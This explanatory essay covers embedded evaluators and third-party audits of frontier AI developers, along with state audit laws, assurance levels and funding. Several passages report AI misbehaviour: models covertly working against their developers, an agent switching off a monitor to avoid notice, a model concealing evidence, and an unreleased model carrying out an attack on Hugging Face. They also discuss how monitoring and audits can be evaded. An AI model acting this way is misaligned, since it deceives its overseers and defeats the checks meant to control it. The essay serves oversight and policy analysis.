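OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI presented the agreements partly as a way to keep its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies had signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the four organisations' different tasks.

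Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.

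Goodfire specialises in analysing models' internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right. The work may be useful, but helping a company's engineers find faults does not hold the company to account.

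METR's agreement with OpenAI lets it set its own priorities and design its own experiments, within the agreed access and the training run that OpenAI selected. METR can sample the model at different stages of training and read the monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, quoted by Mother Jones, that the assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. The two organizations also have a preliminary agreement on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring.

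The table compares three of the agreements. The terms for METR come from CNA and Clubic, those for Apollo mainly from its announcements as quoted by Mowshowitz, and those for Transluce mainly from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
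| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can use, with three exceptions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with a colleague | Employees on an approved list | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents or practices | Two reports | Editorial control, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
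| What the developer can redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | May dispute them publicly without revealing the content | May explain how they affect its conclusions | May say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

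Payment is less of a problem here than in financial auditing. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models. Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

The contracts differ most in what the evaluators can look for. METR's team at Anthropic can browse much as an employee would, so it may come across a problem nobody mentioned. Transluce has to ask OpenAI for anything outside its agreed list, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should discourage unreasonable refusals, but it can't request documents it doesn't know exist.

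Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but, unusually, can't publish any results about that model. This is a serious gap, because an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some authority over the company will read them.

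Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. So OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

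### Testing a claim instead of scoring a model

Apollo's work at OpenAI is an example of claim-based assessment. The evaluator starts with a statement about safety that could be false, then looks for evidence for and against it. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, do not bring out subversion.
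3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

With a list of claims, readers can see which ones the evidence supports and which the evaluator could not settle. With an ordinary test score, they have to work out for themselves what the result implies about safety. The list also makes it easier to notice when a developer's claim is too narrow to reveal much about the wider danger.

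A single well-documented attempt would refute the claim about internal use, such as an AI agent switching off a monitor and writing that it wanted to avoid notice. The claim is probably already false if it covers every model OpenAI has used, since METR described misconduct in GPT-5.6 Sol that included attempts to conceal evidence. The claim is worth testing only if it specifies particular models and a period, and defines what counts as an attempt.

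No search can fully confirm the claim, but a good one can make it much more likely. Suppose that a model made k attempts and that the evaluator's search catches each with probability d, independently of the others. The chance that she finds none of them is

(1 − d)ᵏ.

If there were three attempts and she searches all the logs with a method that catches 80% of attempts, the chance of missing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If she can see only a random tenth of the logs, d falls to 0.08 and that chance rises to 0.92³, or 78%. Finding nothing would then be very weak evidence. The terms of access therefore affect how much a clean result should reassure anyone, even if the evaluator's methods are excellent.

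She could estimate d by inserting invented examples of subversion into the logs and counting how many her search catches. But real attempts may be harder to recognise than invented ones. They may also all be hard to find for the same reason, such as the model having learned to leave its plans out of its written reasoning. The formula then greatly understates the risk of missing them all. So the claim about internal use depends on the claim that subversive reasoning is detectable. If Apollo can't establish that, it can conclude little from finding no suspicious reasoning.

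The result may also be inconclusive because the evidence is ambiguous or comes only from a person's account. An AI agent that deletes a log might be hiding something or freeing up disk space. Or suppose an engineer tells Apollo that an agent suppressed an alert in August, and no record of it survives. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

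This rule sensibly keeps evaluators from publishing employees' mistakes or gossip as fact, but it also lets the company being evaluated decide whether some evidence against it becomes public. The right to report a refusal is a useful safeguard, though a reader who learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm something cannot tell whether it was a false rumour or an embarrassing fact.

### Who chooses the evaluators and the witnesses

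Critics object that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest issues. Some screening is reasonable, because a spy or a competitor's employee could do great damage with this access. But a company could also use screening to keep out a persistent critic, and a refusal on security grounds would be hard to contest.

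Limiting evaluators to approved interviewees is a more serious weakness. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on Apollo's list approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee could not report a manager's mistake to Apollo without the company knowing. OpenAI responds that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. That helps evaluators who already know whom to ask, but does little for an employee who wants to come forward quietly.

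Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the evaluators examine. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but its criticism is based on terms that the evaluators have published.

The evaluators also depend on the developers for future access. For an organisation that exists to study frontier models, losing access could hurt as much as losing a client hurts an audit firm, even if the developer pays it nothing. Transluce has agreed to a short pilot that may lead to broader access, and it could reasonably fear that a harsh first report would make the next agreement less generous. METR has admitted that its need for good relations with companies influenced its Frontier Risk Report.

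Still, dependence has not kept METR from criticising Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

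### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Contact between OpenAI's staff and evaluators became the subject of a public dispute in early October, while the company was still negotiating its contracts. OpenAI had just dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

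Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He says it gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR.

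OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said a thorough investigation had found that all three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what they had discussed in their public letter, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

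The accounts conflict over OpenAI's motive, but they may describe the same conduct. Korbak could have told METR things he considered part of his job and OpenAI considered confidential. Neither side has published what he said and what his instructions allowed, which readers would need to know to decide who is right. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, so it has not broken off the relationship so far, as some had feared.

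The dismissals could affect the evaluators' work even if OpenAI was fully justified. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over sensitive information, at least two of them after contact with outside groups, has a good reason to say as little as possible to the next evaluator. Wang and the others warned of this effect. A developer could reduce it by giving staff written rules on which subjects they may discuss with evaluators, and by promising not to punish anyone who follows them. Anthropic's encouragement to treat METR's team as colleagues helps, but does not by itself protect staff from being punished for what they tell evaluators.

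### The first reports

Readers of METR's reports on Anthropic since the announcement need to know which terms each was written under. On 20 October, five days after Anthropic described METR's new access, METR published a review of another section of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The reviewers had started before the new agreement and worked under the old one, though someone who had read only the news of 15 October could easily have mistaken their review for the work of six people with an employee's access. As Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions during the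 company's review.

In November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic had probably about doubled the pace at which its models improve on well-specified tasks. According to NPR, the assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help, and some people called for new regulation. METR published this uncomfortable finding about a company that had given it access. Six months earlier, it had found Anthropic's own analysis of the subject inadequate.

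Brinsa, a company founder who writes about AI, objects that the public received the verdict without the evidence. Investors also read a financial auditor's opinion without seeing the evidence behind it, but a regulator inspects that auditor's files. No comparable body checks METR's files, so readers of a heavily redacted report have to trust METR's judgement. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat part of the analysis and say whether she agrees, without publishing the evidence.

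OpenAI's programme will take longer to produce results. Transluce will start six weeks of work in early December and finish in January 2027. Apollo's assessment will last four months.

### Evaluators compared with bank examiners

Anthropic justified letting METR in by comparing the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so examiners work on the premises to notice dangerous decisions in time. Clubic notes that Anthropic calls the comparison imperfect.

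The most important difference is that American bank examiners don't need a bank's permission to inspect it. Federal law lets them examine its affairs thoroughly and question its officers under oath, and anyone who corruptly obstructs them commits a crime. Their agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, or remove its executives. METR can see what Anthropic has agreed to show it. It cannot compel an employee to answer, delay the release of a model, or make the company fix a fault.

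The size of the evaluation team also matters. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners who follow procedures established over decades. Krell expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He is probably right that they will miss things, but six people can still learn a lot if they examine the most worrying parts of the company.

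METR can tell the public that Anthropic is taking a dangerous risk, whereas bank examiners must keep their findings and ratings confidential. The bank generally may not reveal them either. One reason is that a bad rating could lead depositors to withdraw their money and ruin a bank that might have recovered. An AI developer has no depositors, so this argument for secrecy doesn't apply to it. After issuing a warning, though, METR has to hope that customers, employees or lawmakers respond.

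Legal powers do not guarantee that examiners will act in time. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its investments and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. In a review of its own work published that April, the Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. They had still identified many of its problems, and the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. But they had not made the bank fix the problems quickly enough, partly because they kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus before taking stronger action.

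The Federal Reserve's supervisors could have forced the bank to act, but depositors could not read their warnings. By contrast, if METR found 31 unresolved problems at Anthropic, it could publish that number and its view of how serious they were, subject to redactions, but it could not order the company to fix them.

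## Audit duties for frontier AI developers: promises, state laws and proposals

Most developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) admit outside examiners only by choice, while American banks are required to. Some of the developers' commitments appear in policies that a company can rewrite on its own. By contrast, an Illinois law will require yearly outside audits from 2028.

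### Promises a company can change

Several developers have published policies on the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

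A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals carry on, less careful developers may build the same dangerous models a few months later. But a pledge to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, because that is when a company has the most to lose by pausing.

No regulator could fine Anthropic for the change, because the pledge was voluntary. Courts can sometimes punish a company for misleading the public about its safeguards, and California is asking a court to do so in its case against OpenAI. But a company that announces a policy change is much harder to accuse of deception.

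Many such promises are also too loose for an outsider to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for outside audits, notes that developers' policies often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about how well their safeguards work.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes four layers of control:

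1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or might hack into systems themselves.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and ensures that managers act on them.

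Many large companies already have a similar structure, but it does not always catch problems. Wells Fargo's internal auditors found most of the relevant controls effective during the bank's sales scandal. An outside auditor, the third layer, might have been harder to satisfy, but the Accord does not define independence, set a testing method or require anyone to publish the results. A company could therefore claim to have kept its promise after a week-long review by a friendly consultant.

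Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no federal agency supervises it. The fourth layer could still have legal consequences for a company incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who consciously ignore a warning system. If auditors report directly to a committee of directors, shareholders will find it easier to prove what the directors knew. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

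### Europe's code and California's rules for auditors

Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it makes it easier for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, to the extent that they can find qualified evaluators. Because so few evaluators are available, that exception could matter a great deal. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

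In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also set up a procedure for removing those that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. Each organisation must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its own methods and funding, but need not report on the developers it has examined.

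SB 813 lets developers choose whether to hire one of these organisations. It gives them a small incentive to do so, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can consider an audit, although the audit does not settle the case.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, an unregistered person may not sell or carry out the audits the law covers, according to the summary published by CalMatters. People will also be able to report misconduct by registered auditors.

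### The Illinois audit

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Illinois borrowed much of its law, SB 315, from these two and added a requirement for outside audits, which neither of them has. The Illinois bill passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

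The bill's text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* explains that the audit duty applies only to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor every year. The state can impose civil penalties for violations, but the bill gives private citizens no right to sue.

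Both thresholds leave gaps. A laboratory that trains a powerful model but sells little could stay below the revenue threshold. Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence as a developer that does not prioritise releasing products. The 10²⁶ figure also excludes the computing power a model uses each time it answers, which developers can increase to make the model more capable.

Law firms differ slightly on what the audit covers. Freeman Mathis & Gary describe a check on whether the developer follows its own framework, while Levi and colleagues describe a broader audit of the developer's compliance. Either way, the auditor will largely judge the company against promises it wrote itself. Auditors of online platforms in the EU do something similar when they start from a platform's own benchmarks.

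### Rules still under discussion

Newsom also asked a group of experts whether California should require developers to accept embedded evaluators and whether it should define what counts as an adequate audit. The group was due to report in November 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would write testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, supports the act, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, has called for a committee vote on it.

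Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how to license AI auditors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". For now, the states' dates are poorly aligned, because California's criteria for auditors are due on the day the Illinois duty begins, and California's register may not open until a year later.

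### Four levels of assurance

None of these laws specifies how thorough an audit must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, so that readers of an audit report can tell how much it should reassure them. They also want audits to cover a whole company. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: criminals misusing a model, the model behaving in unintended ways, someone stealing or tampering with it, and people being harmed by their relationship with it, for example by becoming emotionally dependent.

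An accurate audit of one product can still mislead people about the company. A developer may have other, more dangerous models, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model it never meant to release. A developer may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal. It may remove a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit, so Brundage and colleagues want any certificate to lapse when something important changes.

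| Level | Time and access | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of one system and some internal information | Undisclosed systems, and practices that differ from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months, with partial access to models' internals, company records and interviews in several departments | Problems outside the areas sampled, and sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
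| 3: high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced. The costs are loose estimates. An early METR review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models counts as one of the first level 1 audits. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI also seem to fit level 1. METR's broader access at Anthropic is probably closer to level 2.

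The scale should make it harder for a company to call a few weeks of testing simply "an audit". Its weakness is that it mostly measures what goes into an audit. Nobody has shown how many more problems a level 2 audit finds than a level 1 audit, and in auditing games, more access to a model's internals did not always help. An oversight body could investigate this by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for inspecting audits.

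The proposed rules on independence draw heavily on financial auditing. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they examine, and their firms should not depend on one client for much of their income. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for lenient terms. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion. A body modelled on the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, would set standards, inspect auditors' work and revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

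The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence if governments adopted it. That is a reason to check the contributors' claims that audits are needed, though they are also better placed than most people to know what developers withhold.

### What the two highest levels would need

At levels 3 and 4, auditors must be confident that the company has not hidden a model from them. One method is to account for its computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In a year, they could perform about

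100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

Training a frontier model, as Illinois defines it, takes just over 10²⁶ operations, or about 8% of the company's computing. To rule out a secret training run, auditors would have to account for at least 92% of that computing. If the company had a million chips, they would have to account for more than 99%. Even then, the company could use a tiny amount of computing to strip the safeguards from a model the auditors had already examined.

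The auditors would also need proof that the records are genuine. Researchers are working on ways to show that a particular training run produced a particular model, and on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. These methods are still too slow for the largest models. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software that keeps both the model and the evaluator's questions confidential, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Paying employees who report undisclosed models is a simpler measure.

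In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but they thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They borrowed ideas for level 4 from arms control, because the United States and China might one day need to verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

### Who would pay

Philanthropists and developers fund most evaluators today. SB 813 lets an auditor accept market-rate payment from the company it examines, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The auditor may still favor the company in the hope of being hired again.

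Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold bonds paid the agencies to rate how safe the bonds were, and could choose the agency that offered the best rating. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's, one of the agencies, gave its top rating in 2006 to mortgage securities of which 83% were later downgraded. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating this mistake.

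Shopping for ratings can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies mistakenly gives a weak bond the top rating 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the seller asks all three and publishes only the best rating, the chance of a misleading top rating is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%.

A developer could do the same by commissioning several evaluations and publishing only the most favorable one. Pooled funding wouldn't prevent this if the developer could still choose the evaluators, so the developer would also have to disclose every evaluation it commissioned.

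Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $500,000 from a company at the Illinois threshold, about the price of a level 1 audit, and $20 million from one with revenue of $20 billion. Brundage and colleagues also discuss payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's loss stops at the limit of its policy, so it has little reason to pay for tests of catastrophes that would cause damage far beyond that limit. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model because there is so little evidence. Gujarat's reform of pollution audits succeeded, but a central fund was only one part of it, so the success cannot be credited to the fund alone.

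The comparison with rating agencies fits METR less well because METR depends on developers for access, not fees. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in". A legal right of access could solve that problem, but a common fund would not.

### Who could do the work

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo between 15 and 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. If METR sent a team of six, like the one at Anthropic, to each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, it would need 36 people, which is most of its staff even if it had 50.

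Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. That may be too strict, since a financial auditor can check a factory's accounts without being able to run the factory. But someone on the audit team must understand each part of the system well enough to notice a false explanation.

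The people who know frontier models best have often worked for a developer and may still own its shares. Barring them all would leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. They also suggest training academics and shielding good-faith auditors from lawsuits. Without that protection, a small audit firm might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, fearing that a much richer developer would sue over an unfavorable report.

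A staff shortage also makes it harder to keep evaluators independent when they work inside a company. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving auditors desks alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Regulators can rotate bank examiners before they grow too close to a bank, but an organisation with a few dozen people has few replacements to send.

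### Doing the minimum and testing for show

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead that companies will run voluntary tests to reassure the public without trying to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

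Evidence for O'Shaughnessy's view comes from New York City, where some employers met their duty to audit hiring software by using audits based on random numbers. Voluntary evaluations of AI developers have also had substance, since METR has published findings awkward for Anthropic. But even an employer that does the minimum has to publish something outsiders can criticise, whereas a developer that volunteers for tests can narrow or stop them when the results become inconvenient.

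The harm from minimal compliance depends on what the law requires. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is very hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Lawmakers would therefore do better to guarantee auditors access, independence and the right to publish, and let them choose the tests.

The auditor also needs a standard to apply. In Illinois, an auditor has more ways to find a company in breach if its framework makes precise promises, so companies have a reason to promise less. Anthropic's old pledge to pause would have been risky to leave in its framework under such a law. If developers' frameworks become vaguer as the first audits approach in 2028, the state will need to set some of the standards itself.
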